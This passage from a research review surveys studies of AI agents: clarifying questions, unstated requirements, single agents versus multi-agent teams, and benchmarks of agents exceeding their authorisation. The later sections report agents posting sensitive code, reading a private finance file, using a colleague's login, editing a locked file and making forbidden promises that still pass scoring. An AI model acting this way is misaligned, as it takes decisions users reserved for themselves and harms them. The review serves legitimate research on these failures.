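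On MCP-Atlas, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded 40 percent of the time. Learning it after 10 percent of the work raised success to 78 percent, almost as high as with full instructions. Learning it after 30 percent raised success only to 50 percent, and after 70 percent it no longer helped. A missing input stayed somewhat useful for longer. Success was 33 percent without it, 46 percent if it came early and 36 percent if it came halfway. When it came 90 percent of the way through, success fell to 25 percent, so the interruption seems to have done harm.

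In the software tasks, by contrast, learning the goal when the work was 90 percent done still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. The paper's abstract states that after the midpoint any answer is worse than none, which is a much stronger claim than these figures support. A likely reason the two sets of results differ is that the MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so a late answer leaves almost no time to start again, whereas a programmer can often rewrite a few lines at the end. Both sets are small, with about 20 combinations of task and model behind each of the goal figures.

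Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions on their own, in 100 office-work sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43 percent of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These first questions seem late for asking about the goal. However, even early answers about the goal made no difference on these tasks, because the agents mostly failed regardless, so the sessions can't be used to measure the harm from asking late.

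### How models fill the gaps they don't ask about

Sometimes a model has no one to ask about gaps in its instructions. For example, a company that builds a travel assistant writes its standing instructions once, and the assistant then answers thousands of customers who have never seen them. The model has to guess whatever the developer left out.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that their instructions leave out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three products, including a travel assistant, and wrote instructions that each stated half of a product's requirements. They counted an unstated requirement as met if a model's answers satisfied it at least 98 percent of the time. Models met 41 percent of the unstated requirements by this strict standard.

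Models met 71 percent of formatting requirements without being told, the highest rate for any type of requirement. They met 23 percent of requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Developers were not very good at telling which requirements they needed to state. Models met 65 percent of the requirements that came from existing developers' instructions when these were left unstated.

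The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 45 percent of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. The theory predicts this, since a more capable model should infer more from the same words. But the guesses were unstable. When Yang and colleagues ran the same instructions on a newer version of a model, performance on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o, between May and August 2024, made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

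A newer model can therefore guess more requirements overall but stop meeting one that a developer relied on. The developer may not notice for some time, because developers don't test for requirements they never wrote down.

Stating every requirement also caused failures. The models met 98.7 percent of requirements when each was given alone, but with 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85 percent and Llama 3.3 70B met 80 percent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones can very likely handle longer lists. The instability may last longer, since each new version brings new default behaviour, which determines how it handles unstated requirements.

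### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to ask questions. If a grader looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by asking a careful question, and an unhelpful question gets no reward.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a training method called CIGAsk, which rewards two things separately. The first is a useful question. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, $h$ the conversation so far, including the model's question, and $u$ the user's reply. A fixed copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the reply:

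$$\text{IG} = \log P(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P(y^* \mid h)$$

If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 60 percent, the gain is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the request, the gain is close to zero. The second reward is 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request, and −0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

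Li and colleagues tested this on questions about company accounts. One question asks for an amount without giving the year, but the table has figures for two years. A model trained only to imitate good conversations never asked for clarification. A model that was merely told it could ask did so for 41 percent of clear questions and 33 percent of ambiguous ones. After CIGAsk training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked about 87 percent of ambiguous questions and 26 percent of clear ones. Its answers also improved, with their score for word overlap with the correct answer rising from 0.58 to 0.80.

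The model would still ask many needless questions, because most requests in the test are clear. Only about 16 percent are ambiguous, so in 1,000 requests it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, making three in five of its questions unnecessary. By the earlier calculation of when to ask and when to guess, this could still be worthwhile if mistakes are serious enough.

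A larger version, with 3 billion parameters, did better, asking for clarification on 54 percent of ambiguous questions and 18 percent of clear ones. But it still needed the second reward to learn when to ask. Without that reward, it asked for clarification on only 17 percent of ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once and tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how much of this training a leading model would need.

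Two other results suggest that skill at asking questions is fairly general and doesn't require a huge model. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions in database tasks, and its questions in programming tasks improved too. Training on programming tasks also improved questions in database tasks. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write questions about incomplete bug reports. A separate coding agent given the answers solved about 37 percent of the tasks, as it did when GPT-5 wrote the questions. The small model asked three questions per report, compared with five for GPT-5.

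This lends some support to the view that orchestration will disappear. If training can teach a model when to ask, developers don't need a separate component to decide when to interrupt the user. They still need a user who knows the answer and a way for the model to ask them.

### A task with only a few possible meanings

The results look very different when a system's designers have already listed everything a request can mean. In *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience*, Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) had models turn a mobile-network operator's typed instructions into settings for five controls: whether to favour service quality or low cost, how strongly to favour it, the minimum number of servers, any scheduled event to prepare for, and a standing instruction for the software at each site.

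An operator might write that a major product launch is happening tonight and that the network should "spare no capacity". The system should favour quality at full strength, but it should not schedule an event, because the operator gave no time for one.

The researchers tested 40 instructions three times each. Some were misspelt, some mentioned a concern only to dismiss it, and some were so vague that the right response was to change nothing. GPT-5.4-Mini set all five controls correctly 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 52.5 percent for a program that looked for keywords. The keyword program was nearly as good as the models at picking out server numbers and events, which operators state in fairly predictable words, but it was right about the strength of a preference only a quarter of the time.

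Much of the models' success came from the choice of the five controls, which had already closed most of the requirement gap. The researchers also wrote both the instructions and the correct answers, so the figures don't cover operators who want something that isn't on the list.

The only mistake either model made was to change settings nobody had asked it to change. GPT-5.4-Mini did this in only about seven of 120 cases. But the models could not ask questions, and the system applies the settings without further review, so an unrequested change would go straight to the network. An agent that acts when it should consult the user can easily exceed its scope as well.

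### Real vagueness and simulated users

Deleting information from a request leaves an unusually well-defined gap, because someone has already written down the right answer and the simulated user still has it. HiL-Bench requires each gap to have a single, definite solution. This excludes cases like a manager who hasn't yet thought about large refunds, since a simulated user can't make or change a decision. If an agent asks about anything except the planted gaps, the simulated user in HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question", and the agent's precision falls.

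A deletion can also be easier to notice than real vagueness. *LHAW* removed the words "horizontally centered" from one instruction, leaving "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". A careful reader would suspect that something was missing. People are more likely to write "the file" or "a suitable colour", which looks complete. When *LHAW* replaced details with vague phrases of this kind in 233 versions of the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 19 percent, compared with 30 percent when the details were deleted. The published benchmark uses deletion, so it may make the problem look easier than it is.

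People also make mistakes in their requests, such as misremembering a date or insisting on a step that won't work, and removing words from a correct request doesn't reproduce these mistakes. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) adds confident false statements to the questions in half of its test, and the model has to spot and correct them before it answers.

Simulated users are too cooperative in some ways. They reply at once, never lose patience, and seldom misunderstand the question. In the bug-report experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. They acknowledge that the person who reported the bug might know more than the complete report contains, or less.

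In other ways real users are more helpful. They can volunteer a detail the agent didn't ask for, or notice that a half-finished result is wrong. They can also react to a concrete example when they would struggle with an open question. TiCoder uses this idea by showing programmers sample tests to accept or reject. An experiment that only lets users answer direct questions may therefore underestimate how much a real conversation would recover.

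The experiments also don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the researchers looked for details that a model couldn't easily guess. Trinh and colleagues rejected any task that models could solve more than 5 percent of the time without asking. The details people leave out of ordinary requests are often easier to guess.

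## Experiments comparing one model with orchestrated systems

When the instructions are complete, researchers can also test whether a capable model gains anything from the software around it. They usually give the same tasks to one model and to a team of its copies, then compare how often each succeeds. If orchestration only makes up for the model's weaknesses, the team's advantage should shrink as the model improves.

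Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, found this pattern in teams that other researchers had designed for OpenAI's early ChatGPT models. They ran these teams with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, following the original set-ups. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Gain | Gemini alone | Gemini team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
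| MBPP (short programs) | 52.2 | 68.2 | 16.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77 | 85 | 8 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 0.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 87.7 | 20.7 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 3.0 |

The gains here are differences between the scores. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 10.7 for the older HumanEval result, which doesn't match the two scores beside it, and one of 9 for GSM8K, perhaps because of rounding.

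The gains had to shrink somewhat, since a model that scores 93.8 percent alone can gain at most 6.2 points. A fairer measure is the share of the lone model's failures that the team corrects, minus any new failures. With the newer model, this share fell from 33 to 6 percent on MBPP, from 35 to 13 on GSM8K, and from 63 to 31 on HumanEval, so the newer model did benefit less from the team. But the older figures come from the papers that introduced the teams, whose designers had an incentive to present them favorably, and the comparison includes only one newer model.

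Gao and colleagues also compared answers question by question. On about 80 percent of questions, the single model and the team either both succeeded or both failed. The team caused some of the remaining failures itself. In a maths debate, one agent correctly answered 55, a summariser told the others only that the results were inconsistent, and in the next round the same agent answered 28. The summary had left out the correct solution, the kind of loss that makes handoffs risky in theory.

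The exception was AIME, a much harder maths competition, where teams still beat the lone model but read 220 times as much text as it did and wrote 11 times as much. Teams may therefore keep an advantage on problems at the limit of what a model can do, even as models improve.

### The 45 percent rule

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader comparison, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, with one agent and with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate one another. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, and its agents also message one another directly. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and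 arrangement, all with the same prompts and tools and roughly the same reasoning budget.

The results varied widely. The table orders the six kinds of work by a single agent's average score across the models. The changes are relative, so the 81 percent improvement in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of tasks, and the 70 percent decline in Minecraft is a fall from 56.8 to 17.0 percent.

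| Work | One agent (% solved) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8 | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +6% | −11% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft can't be usefully split up this way. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

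Kim and colleagues also drew a general rule from the data: extra agents stop paying once one agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks alone. The rule comes from two terms in an equation they fitted to predict a system's score:

$$0.040\,a - 0.236\,aP$$

Here $a$ is the number of agents, on a logarithmic scale, and $P$ is the single agent's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents helps when $0.236P$ is less than 0.040, that is, when $P$ is below about 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a score of about 45 percent.

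The threshold is very uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average score to 0.66 above it.

The second coefficient is uncertain too. The 260 results come from only six kinds of work, and results from the same kind of work tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than 260 independent experiments would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the coefficient was no longer statistically significant. Another coefficient remained significant, which shows that systems score higher on tasks that one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues treat this as confirmation of their rule, but it mostly shows that some tasks are easier for every system, and it doesn't show that adding agents to those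 tasks does harm.

Task structure could also explain much of the pattern. Teams won by a wide margin on only one kind of work, where single models happened to score below 45 percent, and lost badly on only one, where single models happened to score above it. Kim and colleagues think that whether a task can be divided matters more than how hard it is. Working alone, OpenAI's models solved an average of 46.5 percent of the financial tasks. Under the 45 percent rule, using a team should make almost no difference at that level, but centralised teams of the same models solved 79 percent.

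The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, covering software repair and command-line work. But each combination used only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points. Kim and colleagues also compared the lone agent with whichever of the four teams did best, and taking the best of four noisy scores tends to overstate how much teams help. Yang and Shi simulated a check of this size. They found that the rule would do this well only 4 percent of the time if a team's gain fell by three points for every ten-point rise in the lone agent's score, and 1 percent of the time if the gain didn't depend on that score. The result is some evidence for the rule, but it was lucky in either case and is a poor guide to how often the rule will be right.

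The full equation accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting. This is only slightly more than the 36 percent accounted for by an equation with just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. But the full equation picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the held-back combinations, so it is more useful for choosing between arrangements on familiar kinds of work than for predicting how well any of them will do.

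Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures, which are easy to misread, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the agents' logs. The teams' task failure rate, a simpler measure, was about 1.1 to 1.3 times the lone agent's.

### Conversations with a customer

In all of Kim and colleagues' tasks, the agents worked without a user. Yang and Shi tested the 45 percent rule in customer service in October 2026, using simulated conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They publicly registered their plan beforehand and logged every later change to it. In their centralised team of agents, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a policy adviser answered questions about company rules, and only a database agent could use tools. Another model played the customer.

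The team did worse than a single agent built from the same model in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 12 to 44. The rule was right about all ten combinations in which the single agent clearly scored above 45 percent, but always choosing the single agent would have been right about those too. The rule was wrong about both combinations in which the single agent clearly scored below 45 percent. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5-nano fell from 33 to 19 percent with a team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34 to 12.

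Two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Yang and Shi couldn't tell whether the team's disadvantage grows as models improve. They estimate that the gain from a team falls by 0.41 points for each extra point of capability, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.51 to a rise of 0.68.

Measuring this is harder than it looks. Suppose a model solves half its tasks both with and without a team. If it happens to solve 56 percent in the test of the lone agent, the team will seem to lose 6 points, and if it happens to solve 44 percent, the team will seem to gain 6. Anyone who plots the gain against the lone agent's score will see a downward slope that comes entirely from luck. Yang and Shi show that, in large samples, the measured slope is:

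$$\lambda\beta - (1 - \lambda)$$

where $\beta$ is the true slope and $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in lone-agent scores that reflects real differences in ability. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and capability makes no difference to the gain, the measured slope is still −0.2. Yang and Shi avoided the problem by judging each model's capability from its scores at the other two companies. A similar effect may have exaggerated the second term of Kim and colleagues' equation, because the lone agent's score appears there both as a result to explain and as a predictor.

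Most of the team's loss came from hitting a limit on how much it could write. For each model and company, Yang and Shi set this limit at four times what one agent writes in a fairly long conversation, counting private reasoning and messages between agents. A third of the team's conversations hit the limit, and these account for 74 percent of the loss. Yang and Shi then removed the limit for the three combinations of model and company with the lowest lone-agent scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's team matched the lone agent's score with 5.5 times the usage, while GPT-5-nano's team was still ten points behind on the telecom tasks.

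The team also had a serious flaw in that the orchestrator planned without seeing the tool schemas, which tell a model each tool's name and what information it needs. Of the orchestrator's orders to change the database, the database agent carried out only a quarter exactly as written. About 13 percent named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted another 41 percent. Yang and Shi had committed to fixing such a failure and rerunning the experiment. They built the fix, and in a small trial the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written, but they did not rerun the main experiment.

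The 28-point loss therefore applies to this team, and a team whose orchestrator had information about its tools might lose by less or even win. The loss also comes from tests of fairly small models, the strongest of which were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It depends somewhat on the simulated customer too. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, GPT-5-nano's airline team beat the lone agent by 10 points, compared with 3 in the main experiment, though this was one of many comparisons and the difference could be chance.

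### Automatic teams and a hand-built one

A single model can also use extra computing power. In *self-consistency*, it answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is chosen. If a model is right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five answers is right about 68 percent of the time. A team of models that uses five times the computing power of a single answer should at least be right more often than that.

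Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that automatically designed teams of agents usually don't outperform a single model. They tested six programs that design such teams, some of which create a new team for each question, on science questions, advanced maths, software repair and web research. Taking five answers from one model and choosing by vote generally did as well as the teams or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was advanced maths with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where some of the teams were clearly ahead.

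The teams of agents often did less than their designs implied. Of the 14 final designs that the program AFlow produced, half ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, GPT-5 agents with different specialist roles agreed immediately more than 90 percent of the time, and giving every agent the same generic role worked slightly better than specialist roles, at 54.4 percent against 53.4 percent. MAS-Zero generated further answers over several rounds, but its checker chose an answer from the later rounds less than 15 percent of the time. Much of the extra cost went to generating answers that did not affect the result.

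Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task suited to a team of agents. Each problem contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades, and the system must work out which investor could first, or last, have reached a certain profit or loss. The calculations for different investors are independent, so agents can do them at the same time. The automatic teams again seldom beat a vote, and never did so at low cost. A team the researchers designed by hand raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0 to 96.5 percent at about the same cost as voting.

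This result is hard to reconcile with the 45 percent rule, since GPT-5 was already above the threshold and still gained almost 40 points. The open model GPT-OSS-120B started much lower, at 26.1 percent, and gained only 10 points. GPT-4o kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes that no arrangement of agents could fix. A stronger model may need less help from orchestration but also be able to use more of it, so its gain could be smaller or larger than a weaker model's.

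It is unclear how much of the gain came from having several agents. In the hand-built team, an ordinary Python program sent each investor's trades to a pair of agents, one to find the prices and one to calculate, and then compared the resulting dates itself. The voting baseline had to work through the whole problem in text. A single model that could write and run its own code might have done much of what the Python program did, but Jwalapuram and colleagues did not test this.

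### What a good plan has to preserve

The same team of agents can do well or badly depending on how the work is divided. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure the quality of that division on its own. A model receives a job already split into 10 to 1,000 tasks and the dependencies between them. It assigns each task to an agent and chooses how much of each result to pass on. A simulator then estimates the quality, time and cost without running any of the agents.

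Ren and colleagues found that keeping essential information mattered more than adding agents, and that working in parallel helped less as coordination failures built up. The simulator's assumptions partly guarantee this. If a plan fails to pass on a result that another agent needs, the simulator counts the result at half its quality. A task that needs two perfect results but receives only one then starts with an input quality of $\sqrt{1 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.71, and the loss carries over to every later task that depends on it.

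Across six models, the simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.816 with the quality of real work by Claude Code. But six models is a very small sample, and when Ren and colleagues left out one model at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.95. The simulations can suggest why a plan fails, but they are weak evidence of how much a real team would gain or lose.

The simulations also suggest that dividing work among agents should help less as models learn to use longer records well. Each simulated agent can hold only so much text, and once its record is full it has to compress earlier results, which may reduce quality. A single agent doing the whole job fills its record soonest, so dividing the work clearly helps when the limit is tight.

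### The rest of the harness

A team's loss to a single agent is evidence against dividing the work, but not necessarily against the other parts of a harness. Yang and Shi separated the two in a follow-up experiment by giving one agent a version of the team's routine. The agent wrote a plan, checked it against company policy and then reviewed it before acting, all within a single record and under the same budget as the team. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

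| Model and company | Plain agent | Agent with planning routine | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The planning routine made no detectable difference in any of the three cases, although the agent wrote about five times as much with it. The team did worse than the agent with the routine on both telecom tests, so planning itself didn't cause the team's worse results. The cause was either dividing the work or hiding from the planner the tool schemas that the single agent could see. The routine didn't help even though these were weak models with plenty of room to improve, which shows that orchestration added to make up for a model's weakness doesn't always succeed.

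The tools an agent has can matter far more. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a single agent to operate business software, on 729 tasks such as ordering equipment and updating records. The agent either chose from a fixed catalogue of tools, clicked through web pages, or used a *terminal*, where it could type commands and write programs to communicate with the software directly. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

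| Model | Tool catalogue | Web browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 68.9 | 77.5 |

The terminal agent performed about as well as the browser agent with three of the models and better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was also much cheaper, costing $0.56 per task with Sonnet 4.6, compared with $3.29 for the browser agent.

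The catalogue agents did badly mainly because their catalogues lacked necessary tools. One agent, asked to order an iPad Pro, found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. On the largest platform, ServiceNow, 210 of the 330 tasks were impossible with the tools provided. Even on tasks that were possible for all three kinds of agent, Sonnet 4.6 solved only 52 percent with the catalogue, compared with 73 percent with the terminal, because many tools let it fill in only some of the fields it needed.

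Bechard and colleagues then replaced the catalogue with a single general tool that could send any request to the software. Sonnet 4.6 solved 73.5 percent of the tasks with it and Opus 4.6 solved 79.2 percent, about the same as with a terminal and at lower cost. Most of the terminal's advantage over the catalogue therefore came from flexible access to the software. This fits Sutton's lesson, because a capable model did better with one general tool than with 83 specialised ones that people had chosen for it. But the tasks were mostly short, and a terminal might matter more for sorting through thousands of records.

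Memory is one part of the harness that did help. When Bechard and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 keep notes from one task to the next, its success rate rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext, a less common business system, by 3.4 on ServiceNow and by 1.6 on the popular programming platform GitLab. The notes also cut the cost per task on ServiceNow by 44 percent. The model wrote 25 files of notes about ERPNext and only two about GitLab, which it presumably knew well from training. One ERPNext note describes a setting that sounds as if it requires a sales order for every invoice but does the opposite when turned on. A more capable model would discover such quirks faster, but without memory it would have to rediscover them every time. The researchers ran the tasks only once, in a fixed order, so these gains are rough estimates.

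Adding a part to a system can also bring no benefit until the model is good enough to use it. On ServiceNow, Sonnet 4.6's terminal agent solved 55 tasks that its browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. An agent that always picked the right one would have solved 89 percent of tasks, compared with 74 percent for the terminal alone. Yet when Sonnet 4.6 had both, it solved only 72 percent. It used the browser for 82 percent of its actions, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for working with data. Opus 4.6 improved from 79 to 83 percent when it had both. This gain is small, but it is consistent with the results for the hand-built team, which helped GPT-5 more than weaker models.

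So a better model can make some parts of a harness redundant and other parts worthwhile. The Claude Code team shortened its standing instructions for newer models, which is an example of redundancy. This evidence is informative because the team could see how its own product behaved, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison, and it concerns instructions, not permissions or memory.

### What these experiments count as success

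All of these experiments score an agent against an answer or condition written beforehand, so the score can miss things that the person behind the task would care about. In Yang and Shi's airline tasks, the official score depends on the final state of the database and on whether the agent gave the customer certain required information. An agent can promise something the airline forbids and still pass, as long as it never enters the promise in the database. A judging model found a forbidden action or offer in 27 of the lone agent's 415 successful conversations (6.5 percent) and a similar share of the team's, 17 of 332 (5.1 percent), but nobody checked the model's judgments against human opinion. Bechard and colleagues' tests check whether the agent made the requested change but not whether it changed anything else, although a separate audit found few unintended changes.

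Scoring of this kind is a reasonable way to test whether a planner or a team makes up for a model's weakness. It can't show whether the written condition was what anyone wanted, and it gives no credit to software built to find out. Suppose a benchmark includes a $1,500 refund that the company's written policy allows. An agent that pays it at once passes, while one that first asks a manager uses more of its budget and can at best get the same score, even if a real manager would have realised from the request that the policy needed a limit.

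## Experiments on whether stronger models keep to what they were told

An agent can finish a task correctly and still do something nobody authorised. Suppose Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages, all of which turn out to be unimportant. The agent would pass a test that checked only the list or only whether it had caused harm, even though it made decisions Emily had kept for herself.

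*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce AuthorizationBench, a set of tasks that separately measures whether agents succeed and whether they overstep.

### Success and scope

Each task in AuthorizationBench has a contract with three parts:

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

Each task has a user instruction $I$, a list $\mathcal{C}$ of conditions for completing it, and a list $\mathcal{O}$ of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, a programmer asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it read a forum but not post there. One agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. It met a condition in $\mathcal{C}$, so it completed the task, but it also overstepped by taking an action in $\mathcal{O}$. Such an action counts as overstepping even if it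 does no damage.

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, found in news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task in a simulated environment, then made 242 more tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The agent can always finish without overstepping, but nothing blocks it if it does. It can also question a simulated user, who refuses any out-of-scope proposal but doesn't volunteer where the limits are.

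The team ran all 286 tasks with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. A model judged whether agents had overstepped, and a person who checked 100 of the runs agreed with it in 97.

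The judge checks only for the actions listed in $\mathcal{O}$, so it misses any other overstep. But some of the 19.2 percent may be cases where the agent misread the limits, which it had to infer from ordinary language. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent overstepped under different conditions.

| Condition | Overstepped | Compared with | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | 19.1 | Low reasoning effort | 19.3 |
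| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0 | Agent did not | 21.6 |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5 | Malicious instruction planted in the environment | 17.6 |
| Overstepping causes direct harm | 17.9 | It causes no direct harm | 20.8 |

The agents were more likely to overstep under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted a malicious instruction for them to find. Developers have worked hard to make models ignore planted instructions, which may explain the difference. If so, the training taught models to resist a specific attack better than it taught them to stay within a request in general. The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps could easily be due to chance.

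### Does skill at the task help?

Zhang and colleagues report no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping across their 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Their p-value of 0.99 means the measured correlation was almost exactly zero, but the true correlation could still be different from zero. Even if the 24 results were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.4, and they are not independent because they come from only four models. Three of the models completed about 95 percent of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 83 percent, so the test mostly compares one model with three that scored nearly the same.

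The individual runs are better evidence. Agents overstepped in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs they completed, or 19.1 percent, and the published totals imply that they also overstepped in about a fifth of the 537 runs they didn't complete. So completing a task doesn't indicate that an agent stayed within its scope. But tasks that three models nearly always complete can't show whether a far more capable model would overstep less.

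Varying the reasoning effort of a single model keeps its alignment training the same, whereas different models may have been aligned differently. If agents overstepped mainly because they hadn't thought enough about the request, more thinking should have helped. Overall it made no detectable difference, and the changes in the 12 pairings of model and harness ranged from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 5.6.

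More effort does not always make a model more skillful. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort often kept exploring until it ran out of steps. When a user asked it to find the quarter's target figure in its workspace, it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and never finished the task.

Asking the user looks more promising. Agents asked before finishing in 32 percent of runs, and Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40 percent lower in those runs, after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused this difference, since an agent that asks may already be behaving more cautiously. Even if asking caused all of it, agents that always asked would still overstep in about 14 percent of runs.

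*DelegationBench* (2026) points out that AuthorizationBench measures only overreach, so an agent that asked about everything would not be penalised for its needless questions. It also found that models ask less often while acting than their own judgments about the same situations suggest they should. This is a small piece of evidence that agents sometimes recognise a decision as the user's and make it anyway.

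### Why one in five is not an everyday rate

A user who reads that agents overstep in 19.2 percent of runs might expect trouble with every fifth request. The figure can't support that, because every task in AuthorizationBench contains something that could lead an agent to overstep. The everyday rate also depends on how often such situations come up. If $s$ stands for a type of situation, then:

$$P(\text{overstep}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{overstep} \mid s)$$

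These experiments estimate the last term for situations the researchers chose. Measuring $P(s)$, the probability that a situation arises, requires data from ordinary use. If agents overstep in 20 percent of tempting situations, and one job in 50 contains such a situation, those situations lead to overstepping in 0.4 percent of jobs. If one job in five contains one, the figure is 4 percent.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions at a natural point and had a language model continue each one by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's actions. They steered the sessions towards three situations: one where the user only asked questions and never requested a change, one where the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was within reach, and one where the task called for editing a locked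 file.

Depending on which figure is reported, the agents in these situations could be accurately described as overstepping almost always or almost never. Across three models, they took the unauthorised action at rates ranging from 1 to 94 percent, but they used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 percent of sessions. A judging model also rated how far the agents had gone beyond their instructions, on a scale from 1 to 10. About seven in ten sessions got the lowest score, and the averages were between 1.4 and 1.5.

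Lim and Neo's sessions were realistic. A judging model had as much trouble telling them from real sessions as telling real sessions from one another, but it could often spot scenarios invented from scratch. An agent said it might be in a test in only five of 900 sessions.

*SNARE* (2026) found an overall overstepping rate of 19.5 percent in scenarios assembled by a program designed to draw out overstepping. The close match with AuthorizationBench is a coincidence, since a different choice of scenarios would have changed either figure.

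### When the limits are in writing

Lim and Neo also revised the project's instructions to explicitly ban changes to the locked file. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had changed the file most often, then stopped entirely, as did DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 still changed it in some sessions. The first two models seem to have changed the file because the limit hadn't been stated clearly enough. Kimi K3's remaining violations are harder to attribute to unclear wording.

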